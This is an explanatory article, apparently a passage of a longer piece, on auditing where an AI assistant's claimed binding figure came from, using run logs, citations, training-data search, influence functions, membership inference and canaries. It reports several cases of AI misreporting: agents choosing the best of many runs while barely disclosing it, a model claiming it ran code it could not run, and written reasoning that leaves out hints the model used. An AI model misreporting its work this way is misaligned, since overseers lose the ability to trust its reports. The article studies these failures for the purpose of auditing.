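Claude Opus 5.5, a language model given the same evidence, made the opposite mistake. It accepted about 95% of the traceable claims, but also 19 of the 47 that came from the wrong source. Of the 52 claims in the test samples that both the model and the checker accepted, 51 were traceable. It seems sensible to run the checker first and then have a person review the remaining claims, with a language model helping to sort them.

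Alfaqeeh and colleagues conclude that most unsupported numbers in these papers are real values reported in the wrong place rather than invented ones. Some of their examples are convincing. One paper reports a fidelity of 0.9992 for its proposed method, but the baseline method achieved that value. Others report a standard deviation as a mean, or a single run as an average.

But the count of 47 against 6 is weaker evidence than it looks. If an agent had invented all 53 numbers, about 47 would still have matched something in the files by chance, assuming invented numbers match as often as the altered ones did. One paper's "overhead multiplier" of 1.57 matches only a line recording that a step took 1.57 seconds, which could easily be a coincidence. An investigator would need to see the agent copy the number to tell a misplaced value from an invented one, and a results file doesn't show that.

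Checking only a few headline numbers can also mislead. The benchmark's judge rated Opus 5.5's papers highly for integrity, but the strict checker certified only 14% of their numbers, compared with 76% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, although almost all of Opus 5.5's numbers occurred somewhere in its files. The judge ran only two or three traceability tests on each paper, so it may have checked the main results, which were correct, and missed the rest. The researchers treat this as a hypothesis because they did not label enough of Opus 5.5's numbers to test it.

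### Mismatched evidence and missing evidence

An audit can also cover claims that contain no number to search for. In *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) audited the records of four automated research systems, including their own, XCIENTIST. They checked whether the cited literature supported the idea, whether the code implemented the idea, and whether the experiments supported the conclusion. They labelled a claim supported if the records confirmed the link, drifted if the records contradicted it, and unverifiable if the records were insufficient to decide.

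One drifted claim concerned a technique for training neural networks to solve heat equations. The system reported that the technique helped slightly on a one-dimensional problem and hurt on two others. In the records, the error on the one-dimensional problem was slightly higher with the technique (0.852) than without it (0.850), and on the other two it was lower with the technique. The system had apparently swapped the "on" and "off" conditions. A check that only looked for the reported numbers in the records would have found all of them and missed the sw
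ap.

In one of the unverifiable claims, the system stated that researchers using two kinds of earlier methods had not separately tested whether a particular set of mathematical functions was sufficient for the task. The auditors found the abstracts of four related papers, but none settled the question, because researchers may run a test without mentioning it in the abstract. To support a claim that nobody has run a test, the log would have to show which papers the system searched for and how much of each it read. Even then, it would support only a statement like the one about Erdős Problem 728, that a search up to a certain date had found nothing.

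Another claim credited a paper with two findings. The auditors traced the wording to a summary in XCIENTIST's database, but the records contained no text from the paper, so they could not tell whether the paper supported the claim. A reader has the same problem when an agent cites its own notes, which may already be missing a hedge that was in the source.

When each audit used a fixed amount of evidence, 7% of XCIENTIST's 362 records were unverifiable, compared with 42% to 59% for the other three systems. The researchers then had GPT-6 Astra search more widely for evidence on all 198 unverifiable records. It classified 135 as supported and 35 as drifted, and left 28 unresolved. Most of the missing support therefore seems to have been in places the first audit did not cover.

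The comparison between systems calls for some caution because XCIENTIST's developers ran it and each system made different claims. The automated labels are also uncertain. People who reviewed 20 selected records changed six of the labels, partly because they could look at more material.

### Flaws that a finished paper hides

A paper can report every number accurately and still mislead by leaving things out. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) identifies four such failures in AI scientist systems: choosing an unsuitable benchmark, letting test data influence training, misusing a performance measure, and picking the best result after seeing them all. In its experiments, an auditor detected these failures much better with the logs and code than with the paper alone.

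The last of the four shows why. Suppose an agent runs the same method 20 times and reports the best score. If the scores follow a normal distribution, luck alone will put that score about 1.9 standard deviations above the method's true mean, on average. The paper contains a real score from a real run, so a claim-to-evidence checker would certify it, and the other 19 runs appear only in the log.

This happened in InnovationEval, a 2026 study that Alfaqeeh and colleagues describe. Agents trained many nearly identical models and submitted the best result for each dataset. They mentioned this only in passing or not at all, although their transcripts showed that they knew they were doing it. After the evaluator removed the improper selection, little of the claimed improvement remained.

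Logs can also show how early an error began. Zhan and colleagues split the six agents' runs into claims and planned steps, and checked each claim against the documents the agent had retrieved. Between 10% and 15% of claims, depending on the agent, had no support in any retrieved document. For another 7% to 21%, the cited document did not support the claim but a different retrieved document did.

In Gemini's and OpenAI's runs, more than 57% of the errors that led to later errors occurred in the first third of the run. A reader of the final report would see only the later claims, which might follow correctly from an early error.

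The researchers chose 100 questions on which agents were especially likely to fail, so these rates are not typical of everyday use. Their automatic verifier was also wrong about 13% of the time on a standard set of scientific claims, so small differences between the agents mean little. Zhan and colleagues call a claim fabricated if nothing in the recorded run supports it, so their count includes measurements the model remembered correctly from its training data, which are not fabrications.

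### Documents cited and documents used

Suppose the log shows that the model retrieved ten papers and cited one, a paper that does report 40 nanomolar for X and Y. The citation is correct, but the model may still have taken the number from a leaked file name and then looked for a passage that matched it. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call this post-rationalization in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, and they consider a citation faithful only if the model relied on the document.

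If the biochemist wants to know whether the value of 40 is right, a correct citation is enough to lead her to the evidence. Faithfulness matters if she wants to know how the system got the number, for example to decide whether it can find such values without a leak.

Wallat and colleagues found that up to 57% of citations were unfaithful. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the experiment with an added control and different models, and found that roughly one in seven were unfaithful on questions based on Wikipedia. The rate evidently depends a lot on the model and method, so neither figure can be applied to the biochemist's assistant.

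Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents trained with rewards for correct answers. Two attached citations after the fact about as often as the model they were trained from, and one did so slightly more often. A reward for the correct answer doesn't depend on whether the model cites the document it used.

One way to find out which documents mattered is to remove them one at a time and run the question again. Faizan and Alharthi (2026), in *ProvenAI*, built a system that does this. For each document it calculates

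influence = 0.8 × (change in the answer's words) + 0.2 × (change in its citations),

where both changes run from 0 to 1. It then sorts documents into those that the answer cited and used, cited without much use, used without citing, and neither cited nor used.

Their worked example asks whether the film-makers Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality. A small model with 3 billion parameters correctly answered that both were American and cited the right two documents. According to the influence scores, one of the cited documents had little effect on the output, while seven of the eight uncited documents shifted it. Faizan and Alharthi suggest that passages about other American film-makers made the answer "American" more likely.

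The example illustrates the idea but is weak evidence for it. The average influence of the ten documents was 0.97, and no score can exceed 1, so even the document with "little" effect must have scored about 0.7 or more. Removing almost any one document seems to have changed most of the wording, perhaps without changing the answer. The system also sets its threshold for "influential" at or above the median score for each question, so the label describes a document's rank more than the size of its effect. Faizan and Alharthi did not measure influence across all 7,405 questions because it would have taken about ten times as much computation.

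Removing one document at a time can also mislead when sources overlap. If two retrieved papers both report 40 nanomolar, removing either one leaves the number in the answer, so neither appears to have influenced it. The biochemist would have to remove both together. She can run this test only if the log contains the full text of every document and the exact version of the model.

### The model's own account

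If asked where it got the number, the assistant generates its answer by the same process that produced the original claim. Asking is therefore not a substitute for checking the records, although it is much easier.

In April 2025 Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, reported tests of a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3. The model often claimed to have run Python code to get an answer when it had no tool for running code. In one conversation it said that it had done the calculation on a laptop outside ChatGPT and copied over the results. Transluce suggested that this may happen partly because the model's earlier reasoning is removed from its input before the next question. When a user then asks how it reached an answer, the model no longer has access to that reasoning and has to produce a plausible history. A log of tool calls can be used to check such a claim quickly, because it shows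 whether the model made any call to run code.

Many current models write out their reasoning before they make a claim. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Anthropic, 2025) tested how much this text reveals about what influenced the answer. Researchers gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in about 25% of these cases on average, and DeepSeek-R1 in about 39%.

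*Lie to Me* (2026) reports a later test in which Cornish and Rogers gave DeepSeek-R1 445 logic puzzles with hints. The model acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. This result is more worrying for anyone looking for leakage, because a colleague's correct measurement in a shared folder would be a helpful hint.

Suppose the biochemist thinks there is a 25% chance of leakage, and the model mentions leaked information in a quarter of the cases where it uses it. If the model's reasoning doesn't mention a leak, the probability of leakage falls only to 20%. If the model mentioned leaked information in only 2% of those cases, the probability would stay at almost 25%. A mention of a leak would be much more informative, provided that the log confirms it.

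Written reasoning can also mislead when nobody has planted a hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found that models given ordinary questions sometimes justified answers that reflected a bias they did not mention, or used clearly illogical shortcuts. Models trained to reason at length did better but still had the problem. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 date from early 2025, so rates for newer models may differ.

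A run log should still include the model's reasoning, because it can help an investigator decide where to look. For example, if the reasoning mentions a file, she can look for that file in the list of tool calls.

### Hashes and timestamps

All these checks assume that nobody has altered the log. A cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from a file's contents, helps to test this. SHA-256, a common method, produces a 64-character code for a file of any size. Changing "40" to "41" in the file gives a completely different code, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same code.

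A hash can link a result to the code that produced it, but only if someone records the hash when the code runs. In one case audited by Wang and colleagues, an archive contained matching copies of the source code and their hashes, but nothing showed which version each run had used, so the claim remained unverifiable. In another case, reviewers recovered the records of two runs. The hashes in them matched the intended code, so the reviewers could confirm that the results came from the two methods named in the claim.

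To prove that a file existed by a certain date, its owner can send its hash to a trusted timestamping service, which adds the date and signs the result without seeing the file. Anyone who later receives the file can recalculate the hash and check the signature. A computer's own file dates are much weaker evidence, because the owner can change them. The file should also contain some random text, since an outsider could otherwise discover a short secret such as "40 nM" by hashing every plausible value.

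A timestamp proves that the file existed by a certain date. Suppose the assistant's operator timestamps its prediction of 40 nanomolar on 1 March, and another laboratory first publishes that value on 1 June, so the published paper cannot be the source. The prediction could still have come from the laboratory's unpublished data, a rumour or a guess, because the timestamp doesn't show how the operator obtained the number.

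A timestamp also doesn't show that the operator made only one prediction. In the earlier example, seven predictions spaced a factor of four apart would cover the whole range, so an operator could timestamp all seven and later reveal only the successful one.

Linking the log entries makes tampering harder to hide. If each entry includes the hash of the previous one, deleting or changing an entry alters every later hash. An operator who timestamps the latest hash every hour cannot later remove six failed predictions without detection. The operator could still keep a second log in secret or enter something false in the first, so the evidence is stronger if an outside party runs the logging.

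Even a secure and complete log does not establish which documents shaped an answer. Faizan and Alharthi point out that passages a system never cites can influence its answer even when every document and citation in the system is authentic.

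## Looking for the claim in the model's training data

If the run log contains no source for the 40 nanomolar figure, the number may have been in the model's training data. Searching that data is the most direct way to find out, but few developers allow it. Most people have to rely on methods that need only the model's outputs, and these methods usually give much weaker evidence.

### Searching for the exact words

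The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit, is one of the few developers that publish everything they train a model on. The training data for its OLMo-2-32B-Instruct model contains 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens. Scanning all of it for each query would take far too long, so search tools sort the text in advance.

Liu, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Infini-gram*, do this with a suffix array. A suffix is the text from some position to the end, and the array lists the starting positions of all suffixes in sorted order, as a dictionary lists words. All suffixes that begin with "Protein X binds Y" are therefore next to each other, and a computer can find the first and last of them by repeatedly halving the list. For 1.4 trillion tokens, that takes about 40 halvings. The researchers built an index of that size in two days, and it counts any phrase in less than 20 milliseconds on average.

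The index also accepts combinations of phrases. The biochemist could search for documents that contain any of X's names, any of Y's names, and any of "40 nM", "40 nanomolar" or "0.04 µM".

Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, built a tool on this index that starts from the model's answer:

1. It finds the longest stretches of the answer that occur word for word in the training data.
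2. It keeps about one stretch for every 20 tokens of the answer, preferring long stretches with unusual words.
3. It retrieves up to ten documents for each stretch.
4. It ranks the documents by how well their keywords match the question and the answer.

The tool takes about 4.5 seconds to process an answer of average length. In one example, OLMo wrote that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World Fair, and the tool displayed web pages containing those words.

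A match shows that the words were in the training data. Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat the matching documents as the cause of an answer or as evidence for it. A short claim can also match in pieces. "Protein X binds" might appear in one paper and "at 40 nanomolar" in hundreds of papers on other proteins, so the tool could highlight the whole sentence even though no document contains the full claim.

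If the search finds nothing, the biochemist learns more than she would from a failed literature search, because the index covers every document the model trained on. But she can rule out only the wording she searched for. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) shows this problem with computer code. Renaming the variables in a piece of code interrupted the match at each new name, so OLMoTrace found only short fragments that many programs share and no longer ranked the true source first. It did well on snippets of 7 tokens, which rarely contained a renamed variable, but badly on those longer than 15.

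Paraphrase interrupts matches in the same way, and translation leaves almost nothing to match. If a table lists Y in one column and 40 in another, the claim may not appear as a phrase. *SoftMatcha 2* (2026) partly addresses these problems by searching 1.4 trillion tokens for similar as well as identical wording, usually in under 0.3 seconds. It could match "binds" with "attaches to", but because it compares wording, it would not recognise a result restated as a different argument. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) compresses the index so that researchers can search even larger collections, but only for exact matches.

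### Estimating which documents mattered

Finding a document in the data does not show that it affected the answer. In principle, a developer could find out by removing the document, training the model again and checking whether "40" became less likely. Nobody can afford to do this for billions of documents. Influence functions estimate the result from a single trained model, but they require access to its parameters as well as its data. The usual formula is

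influence = ∇L(claim)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇L(document).

L is the loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to a text, so a low loss means a high probability.

- **∇L(claim)** is the gradient of the claim's loss. It has one number for each parameter, which says how fast the loss on the claim would change if that parameter changed slightly.
- **∇L(document)** is the same list for the training document. Training on the document moves the parameters in the direction that lowers its loss.
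- **H** is the Hessian, a table that describes how sharply the average loss on all the training data curves as the parameters change. Multiplying by its inverse, **H⁻¹**, shrinks movements that would disrupt what the model learned from other documents, and allows larger ones where the other documents impose little constraint.

A positive score means that adding the document would make the claim more likely. For example, suppose a model has only two parameters, the claim's gradient is (2, 1), and the Hessian gives a curvature of 1 for the first parameter and 10 for the second. Document A has the gradient (1, 0) and scores 2 × 1 ÷ 1 = 2. Document B has the gradient (0, 4) and scores 1 × 4 ÷ 10 = 0.4. Without dividing by the curvature, B would score 4 and rank above A.

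A model with 8 billion parameters has a Hessian with 64 billion billion entries, so researchers have to approximate it. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) did this for models with up to 52 billion parameters and found that influence was spread over many documents. In the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of scanned sequences accounted for 12% to 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the question.

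Single documents rarely had much effect. A score of 1 means that one more copy of the document would multiply the probability of the answer by about 2.7. Scores above 0.1 were rare, and none exceeded 1 in the eight cases the researchers plotted. If the model gives "40" a probability of 6%, one more copy of a document with a score of 0.1 would raise it to about 6.6%.

Larger models drew on documents with related meanings rather than shared words. When an AI assistant asked not to be shut down, the most influential passage for the largest model came from a novel in which a computer called Hal talks with the crew about being left behind. For the smallest model, with 810 million parameters, the top passages only shared words such as "continue" and "existing".

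Word order also mattered. A document had significant influence only if the phrases related to the question came before those related to the answer. A paper containing the sentence "We measured 40 nanomolar for the binding of Y to X" might therefore have almost no influence on a generated sentence that begins with X and Y and ends with 40.

Grosse and colleagues searched only a fraction of the training data, so they probably missed some of the most influential documents. They also studied models that had not yet been trained to act as assistants. Their scores estimate the effect of a small adjustment around the final parameters, which can differ from the effect of retraining the model.

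### What larger and stricter tests found

Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, searched the complete training data of an 8-billion-parameter model, about 160 billion tokens. They asked the model for facts, such as which country Carleton College is in, and compared their influence method with BM25, a standard way of ranking documents by keywords. To measure actual influence, they trained the model for one more step on each retrieved document and checked whether the right answer became more likely.

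The influence-tracing method was best at finding documents that affected the model's answer, but keyword search was better at finding documents that stated the fact. Many influential documents only strengthened the model's general expectations, such as which names are common. The two kinds of document overlapped more for larger models.

The same study shows that a small test can make a method look much better than it is. An earlier influence method scored 0.401 out of 1 at ranking the right sentences when it had to separate them from 300 wrong ones, but 0.001 when it had to search 19.6 million sentences.

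Other researchers have since applied these calculations to larger models. According to *Follow the Gradient* (2026), a method called LoRIF works on models with 70 billion parameters. Checking the estimates against a known answer is harder, and such checks have used much smaller models. *STRIDE* (2026), for example, evaluates its estimates on models with up to 1.38 billion parameters.

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, ran one of the clearest checks. They trained a small model on Wikipedia, then trained another after removing the sentences that supported the facts the first had learned. The removed sentences included all those they could find that mentioned both halves of a fact, such as Warsaw and Poland. On each of 261 facts, the first model answered correctly and the second did not, so the removed sentences had evidently made the difference. The researchers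 then tested whether influence functions could identify those sentences.

The methods mostly failed to find sentences that mentioned both halves of the fact. On average, such sentences made up at most 26% of the ten most influential, and at most 35% with another collection of text. With one method, two thirds of the top sentences mentioned just one half. Sindlinger and colleagues report that Ruis and colleagues found the documents supporting a fact among the top 500 in only 30 to 55% of cases.

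The retraining may be more relevant to the biochemist than the influence scores. The first model correctly answered 20.5% of 3,221 facts with reasonable support in Wikipedia. After the supporting sentences were filtered out, the retrained model's accuracy fell only to 17.3%. The filter probably missed some of those sentences, but the result also suggests that a model can often give the right answer even when no sentence in its training data states it. These were small models, each trained only once, so the exact figures may not carry over to a modern assistant.

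If the biochemist had full access to the training data, she should start with a keyword search. An influence score could then help her judge whether a paper she had found affected the answer. A list of influential documents about binding in general would not show that the model had guessed, because such lists are also common for facts that models have learned.

### Getting the model to recite a text

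Without access to the training data, the biochemist can still test for a text she suspects was in it, such as her colleague's draft. She could give the model the draft's opening words and see whether it continues with the rest. Researchers call this extraction. She would have to turn off search and saved notes, since either could supply the draft.

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, explain when a recited passage is convincing. If all plausible continuations are about equally likely for a model that never saw the text, the chance of a coincidental match is at most roughly

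number of prompts tried ÷ number of plausible continuations.

Suppose the passage is 50 tokens long and each token had only two plausible options. That allows about 10¹⁵ possible passages, so an experiment with 1,000 prompts would produce the right one by chance about once in a trillion tries. Reproducing only the figure of 40 nanomolar would prove little, because a guess has about a 15% chance of being right.

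If the model recites a long passage, that is strong evidence that it trained on that wording, but it may have seen the wording in another copy. If the colleague also posted the draft on a preprint server, the test would not show whether the model learned the passage from there or from a private conversation. A failure to recite the passage is only weak evidence that the model did not train on it, because models memorise only a small part of their training data word for word.

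### Membership inference

Membership inference uses a weaker signal, which may be present even when the model cannot reproduce a text. In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) tested whether they could tell from a model's predictions that a particular record, such as a hospital discharge, was in its training data. They trained a second model to distinguish predictions on records in the training data from predictions on other records.

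The simplest way to test whether a language model trained on a text is to calculate the text's average loss per token. If the loss is below a threshold, the tester concludes that the model trained on the text. For example, if the model typically gives each token a probability of 20%, the average loss is about 1.6. At 10%, it is about 2.3. With a threshold of 2, only the first result would count as a sign of training.

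Loss also depends on how easy a text is to predict. A standard description of laboratory methods may have a low loss in a model that was not trained on it, while a table of measurements may have a high loss in a model that was. In more sophisticated tests, the tester trains comparison models, some with the text and some without it, to find out whether the loss is unusual for that text.

Duan, Suri and colleagues tested such methods on models with known training data in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) and found that they did little better than chance. Zhang and colleagues attribute many of the earlier successes to differences in date, because testers often compared texts from before a model's cut-off date with texts from after it. If the supposed training texts all dated from before 2017 and the others from 2023 or later, for example, anyone could separate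 many of them by looking for a mention of 2023.

*Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (Das, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) compared published tests of whether a model had trained on a text with "blind" methods, which sorted the texts without consulting the model. The blind methods did better, so the published tests may have detected when a text was written rather than whether the model had trained on it.

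### Why nobody can calculate the false-alarm rate

Zhang and colleagues argue that better methods won't solve the underlying problem. To accuse a developer, the biochemist would need to show that her test rarely gives a positive result for a model that did not train on the draft. The only direct way to show this is to train many models without the draft and test them. She cannot do this for a commercial assistant, because she has neither its training data nor the money.

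Testers have tried three substitutes for the missing models, two of which rely on the cut-off date. One uses texts from after the cut-off, which brings back the problem with dates. The other compares texts from just before and just after the cut-off, which reduces the difference in style and topic. But announced cut-off dates can be inaccurate, and a developer may have collected papers from a particular website long before the official date. The test would then examine papers from before the cut-off that could not have been in the training data.

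A third approach compares the published text with earlier, unreleased drafts. But publishing a version changes what other people write, even if that version was chosen at random from the drafts. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J. K. Rowling chose the name Harry Potter at random and could equally have chosen Leo Osborne. A model trained without her books would still assign a higher probability to "Harry Potter", because its training data would include reviews and encyclopedia articles about him. Similarly, a model could learn the 40 nanomolar figure from a review of a paper that was not in its training data.

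Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, also found that tests that correctly identified a training item often flagged similar items that were not in the data. This is a serious problem for someone who claims that a company used her exact draft. It matters less to the biochemist if she only wants to know whether the number was somewhere in the training data, since a close paraphrase would have been enough.

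### Stronger tests

Membership inference sometimes works. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and Cooper, 2025) trained enough comparison models to run one of the strongest known tests on models with up to a billion parameters. The test worked, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 in practical settings, where guessing would score 0.5. The AUC is the probability that the test rates a randomly chosen training text as more likely to be in the training data than a randomly chosen text from outside it.

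If the familiarity scores of both groups follow normal distributions with the same spread, 0.7 roughly means that a tester who allows a false-alarm rate of 1% will detect only about 6% of training texts. A positive result would still be useful evidence, raising an initial estimate of 25% that the draft was in the data to about 65%. But most results would be negative, and a negative result would barely change her estimate.

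The biochemist couldn't run this test on a commercial model because it requires comparison models. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (2025) describes a test that needs less computation and is based on overlap in short sequences of words. Zhang and colleagues' objection applies to any such test, even one that performs well in the laboratory, because a tester cannot tell how often it would wrongly identify a particular draft as part of a particular closed model's training data.

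### Planting a marker before sharing a draft

A researcher can avoid this problem if she prepares before she shares anything. She puts a canary, a randomly chosen marker, in her draft and later tests whether the model finds it more familiar than the markers she didn't choose:

1. She generates 1,000 random strings of the same length and uses a random number generator to pick one.
2. She records the list and her choice, and timestamps a hash of the record.
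3. She puts the chosen string in the draft and never uses the other 999.
4. When a new model appears, she calculates its loss on all 1,000 strings in the same context and ranks them.

If the model was never trained on the marker, it may still rank some strings above others. But that ranking cannot depend on which string the researcher picked at random, so her string is equally likely to be in any position. The chance that it comes first is 1 in 1,000. In general, the chance that it comes in the top k of N strings is at most k/N. The researcher can calculate this without knowing anything about the model's training.

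She has to count all her tests. If she tests ten unrelated models and none of them was trained on the draft, the chance that at least one ranks her marker first is about 1%. She also has to make sure that nobody quotes the marker elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues suggest hiding it where only a web crawler is likely to read it. For a draft pasted into a chatbot, she could use a different marker for each service and another for the preprint. A positive result would then also suggest how the draft reached the training data.

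Suppose there is a 10% chance that the developer trained the model on her draft, and that a model trained on it would remember the marker well enough to rank it first 20% of the time. If the marker ranked first, the probability that the model was trained on the draft would rise from 10% to about 96%. Any other result would lower it only to about 8%. The test is therefore much better at showing that the draft was used in training than at ruling it out.

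The 20% could be optimistic, since the model may see the string only once and a filter that removes passwords may delete it. A writer could avoid the filter by finding ten places in the draft where either of two wordings would work and tossing a coin for each. This gives 1,024 equally likely versions that all read naturally, although the model may remember such small differences less well than an odd string. The test also requires the model's probabilities for text that the user supplies, which many commercial services do not provide.

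Zhang and colleagues also recommend watermarks, which spread a slight statistical preference for certain words through a whole text. Testers can detect that preference in a model when as little as 5% of its training text carries the watermark. One scientist's drafts would make up far less than that, so a canary is more practical for her.

A canary that ranks first is strong evidence that the model trained on a text containing it, but does not show that the model used that text to produce a particular result. If Buckmaster and Alpöge had put a canary in their drafts and OpenAI's model had ranked it first, OpenAI would have had to explain how the drafts got into the training data. The model could still have found its Navier–Stokes proof from published papers.

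### What a developer's denial establishes

With a closed model, the developer may be the only party that can search the training data. If it denies having trained on a text, the value of that denial depends on whether anybody searched for the text. "We are not aware of having trained on this draft" describes only what some employees know. "We searched all the data used for this version of the model for these twenty passages and found none" is much more informative, though an outsider still has to trust it, and the search could have missed a paraphrase. A developer that has deleted the link between conversations and accounts can still search this way, because the search requires only the text.

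An independent auditor would first need a complete list of the training data, including user conversations, ratings of answers and text written by other models. The last stage of OLMo's training supplied only about 0.03% of its data, but OLMoTrace found a calculation there that matched, word for word, a step in the model's answer to a competition problem. An auditor who saw only the main collection would have missed the match.

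The auditor would also need records that connect this list to the model that produced the claim. A developer may train several versions on different data, so the records should include hashes of the files and a log of when each version used them. Documents that a filter removed should be on a separate list. Otherwise, the auditor could mistake a draft that the company only stored for one it used in training.

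The search is affordable because an index of 4.6 trillion tokens, at seven bytes per token, takes about 32 terabytes. The developer wouldn't have to publish its data, nor the scientist her draft, if both gave access to an auditor who reported only the matches.

Proving that the list is complete would be harder, because a developer could leave out a dataset by mistake or on purpose. A canary would help because the test doesn't depend on the list. If the model ranks the marker first but the search cannot find it, either this is a 1-in-1,000 coincidence or the auditor didn't see all the training data.

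### The EU's public summaries

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. In its July 2025 template for the summary, the European Commission asks developers to name large public datasets and describe other sources in general terms. For text collected from the web, most developers must list the top 10% of domain names by the amount of content they took. They must also say whether they trained on data from users' interactions with their products.

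The template does not ask developers to list individual documents. The biochemist might learn from a summary that a developer collected text from a publisher's website, but not whether that text included the 1998 paper she is looking for. If the number comes from a thesis on a small university's website, the domain may not be in the top 10%, in which case the summary need not list it. As for her colleague's draft, she could learn that the developer trained on some users' conversations, but not whose.

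## Experiments on the model that tell inference from leakage and fabrication

Even if the biochemist can't trace the 40 nanomolar figure to any record, she can experiment on the assistant. She changes one thing about how it answers, asks about X and Y again, and sees what happens to the number.

She needs the same version of the model, so she should start before the company replaces it. The experiments also show only what the model can do. If it can infer 40 from two papers today, it could have done so last week, but it may instead have read the number in her colleague's folder.

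| What she changes | Remembered or leaked value | Inference | Fabrication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks again many times | Recurs | Usually recurs | Varies, unless the model favours one number |
| Asks other models | Recurs if the value was public, but not if it was private | Recurs if they have the premises | Varies, unless the models share a habit |
| Removes the premises | Stays | Disappears | Stays, or changes for no clear reason |
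| Alters a premise | Stays | Moves by a predictable amount | Does not follow the calculation |
| Asks for a derivation | Has gaps, or steps chosen to fit | Has steps that lead to the number | Has gaps, or steps chosen to fit |
| Asks questions whose answers can't have leaked | Accuracy drops | Accuracy holds up | Accuracy stays at the level of guessing |

### Asking the same question many times

If the model gives 40 a probability of 6%, as in the earlier example, ten new attempts will probably produce several different numbers. If it has memorized the measurement and gives 40 a probability of 90%, about nine of the ten answers will be 40. The biochemist has to start a new session for each attempt and turn off saved notes. She also has to leave random token sampling on, because otherwise even a guess would recur every time.

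Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) turned this idea into a measurement in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. They sampled several answers to each question and had a language model group those with the same meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, so "40 nanomolar", "0.04 micromolar" and "a pKd of 7.4" would all be in one group. In its simplest form, semantic entropy is

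H = −Σ p ln p,

where p is the share of answers in a group and the sum runs over all groups. If nine of ten answers agree, H is about 0.33. If they split into groups of 4, 2, 2, 1 and 1, H is about 1.47.

One of their examples is close to the biochemist's question. Sotorasib is a cancer drug that acts on the KRAS protein when it carries a mutation called G12C. When asked for the drug's target, a model sometimes gave G12C and sometimes G12D, a different mutation.

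Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, semantic entropy separated wrong answers from right ones with an average AUC of 0.79, compared with 0.69 for a version based only on wording. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (Kossen, Han and colleagues, 2024) estimates the same quantity from the model's internal state while it writes a single answer. This requires much less computation, but the tester needs access to that state.

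Farquhar and colleagues designed the method to catch errors that change at random between attempts, and they warn that it can't catch errors a model makes consistently. Artificial Wasteland's *The Same Dice*, a self-published but pre-registered experiment, gives an extreme example of consistency without evidence. It asked forty copies of one Claude model to name a number from 1 to 100, and all forty answered 37. If the model also defaults to 40 when it makes up a binding strength, the fabricated value will recur as reliably as a remembered one.

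In another part of that experiment, the copies had to choose a number that few of the others would choose. Eighteen of the forty chose 60, because each derived it from a session identifier they could all see. Shared input can therefore also make samples agree. If every session has access to the colleague's folder, the biochemist will get 40 each time and may mistake the leaked figure for the model's own knowledge.

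How she groups the answers also affects how consistent they look. If she counts everything from 20 to 80 as the same value, a model that knows only the typical range for such proteins may look consistent. If she counts 38 and 40 as different, a sound but approximate inference may look like guessing. An inference can also vary because the model starts from a different relative of Y each time. So she should tabulate the numbers and also read the assistant's reasoning where it is shown.

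### Asking other models

The biochemist could instead ask the same question of models from other companies, which have never had access to her group's folder. If they also answer 40, the folder isn't needed to explain the number, because those models could have learned it from a publication or inferred it from the same premises.

They could also share a habit, since companies train their models on much of the same public text. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues examined more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If a question has three wrong options, models choosing among them at random would agree a third of the time. Models from the same company shared more errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even across companies.

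A second model's agreement can be much weaker evidence when the two models tend to make the same errors. Suppose the biochemist thinks there is a 50% chance that the assistant fabricated the 40, and that a second model would agree 80% of the time if the number had some basis. If invented numbers agree only by chance, perhaps 14% of the time when there are seven distinguishable values, agreement lowers the probability of fabrication to about 15%. If invented numbers agree 60% of the time, agreement lowers it only to about 43%. The 60% comes from multiple-choice questions, where wrong answers can vary less than open-ended numbers can, so the true effect is probably between the two.

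Disagreement between models is also hard to interpret. The second model may not have learned a paper that the first one did, or it may be worse at combining premises. It may also decline to answer more readily, which reflects its training more than anything about the number.

### Removing the premises

If the run log contains two premises from which the model could have inferred the number, the biochemist can test this by removing them. In her case, they are the paper that reports 400 nanomolar for a relative of Y and the paper that shows a tenfold gain from the extra chemical group. She leaves everything else in the input and runs the question perhaps 20 times. The answer 40 should become much rarer if the model had inferred it, but persist if the model had read it in a file that is still available.

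She also has to vary access to the folder, because otherwise she can't tell a useful premise from a useless one. This gives four conditions. Here are some invented results, showing how many of 20 runs produced 40 in each:

| | Premises in the input | Premises removed |
|---|---|---|
| Folder open | 19 | 18 |
| Folder closed | 17 | 2 |

The model can evidently reach 40 from the premises alone, as it did in 17 of 20 runs, or from the folder alone. Both were available in the original run, so the experiment doesn't show which one produced the number. A result of 3 rather than 17 in the bottom left cell would have been more informative, because it would have made inference an unlikely explanation.

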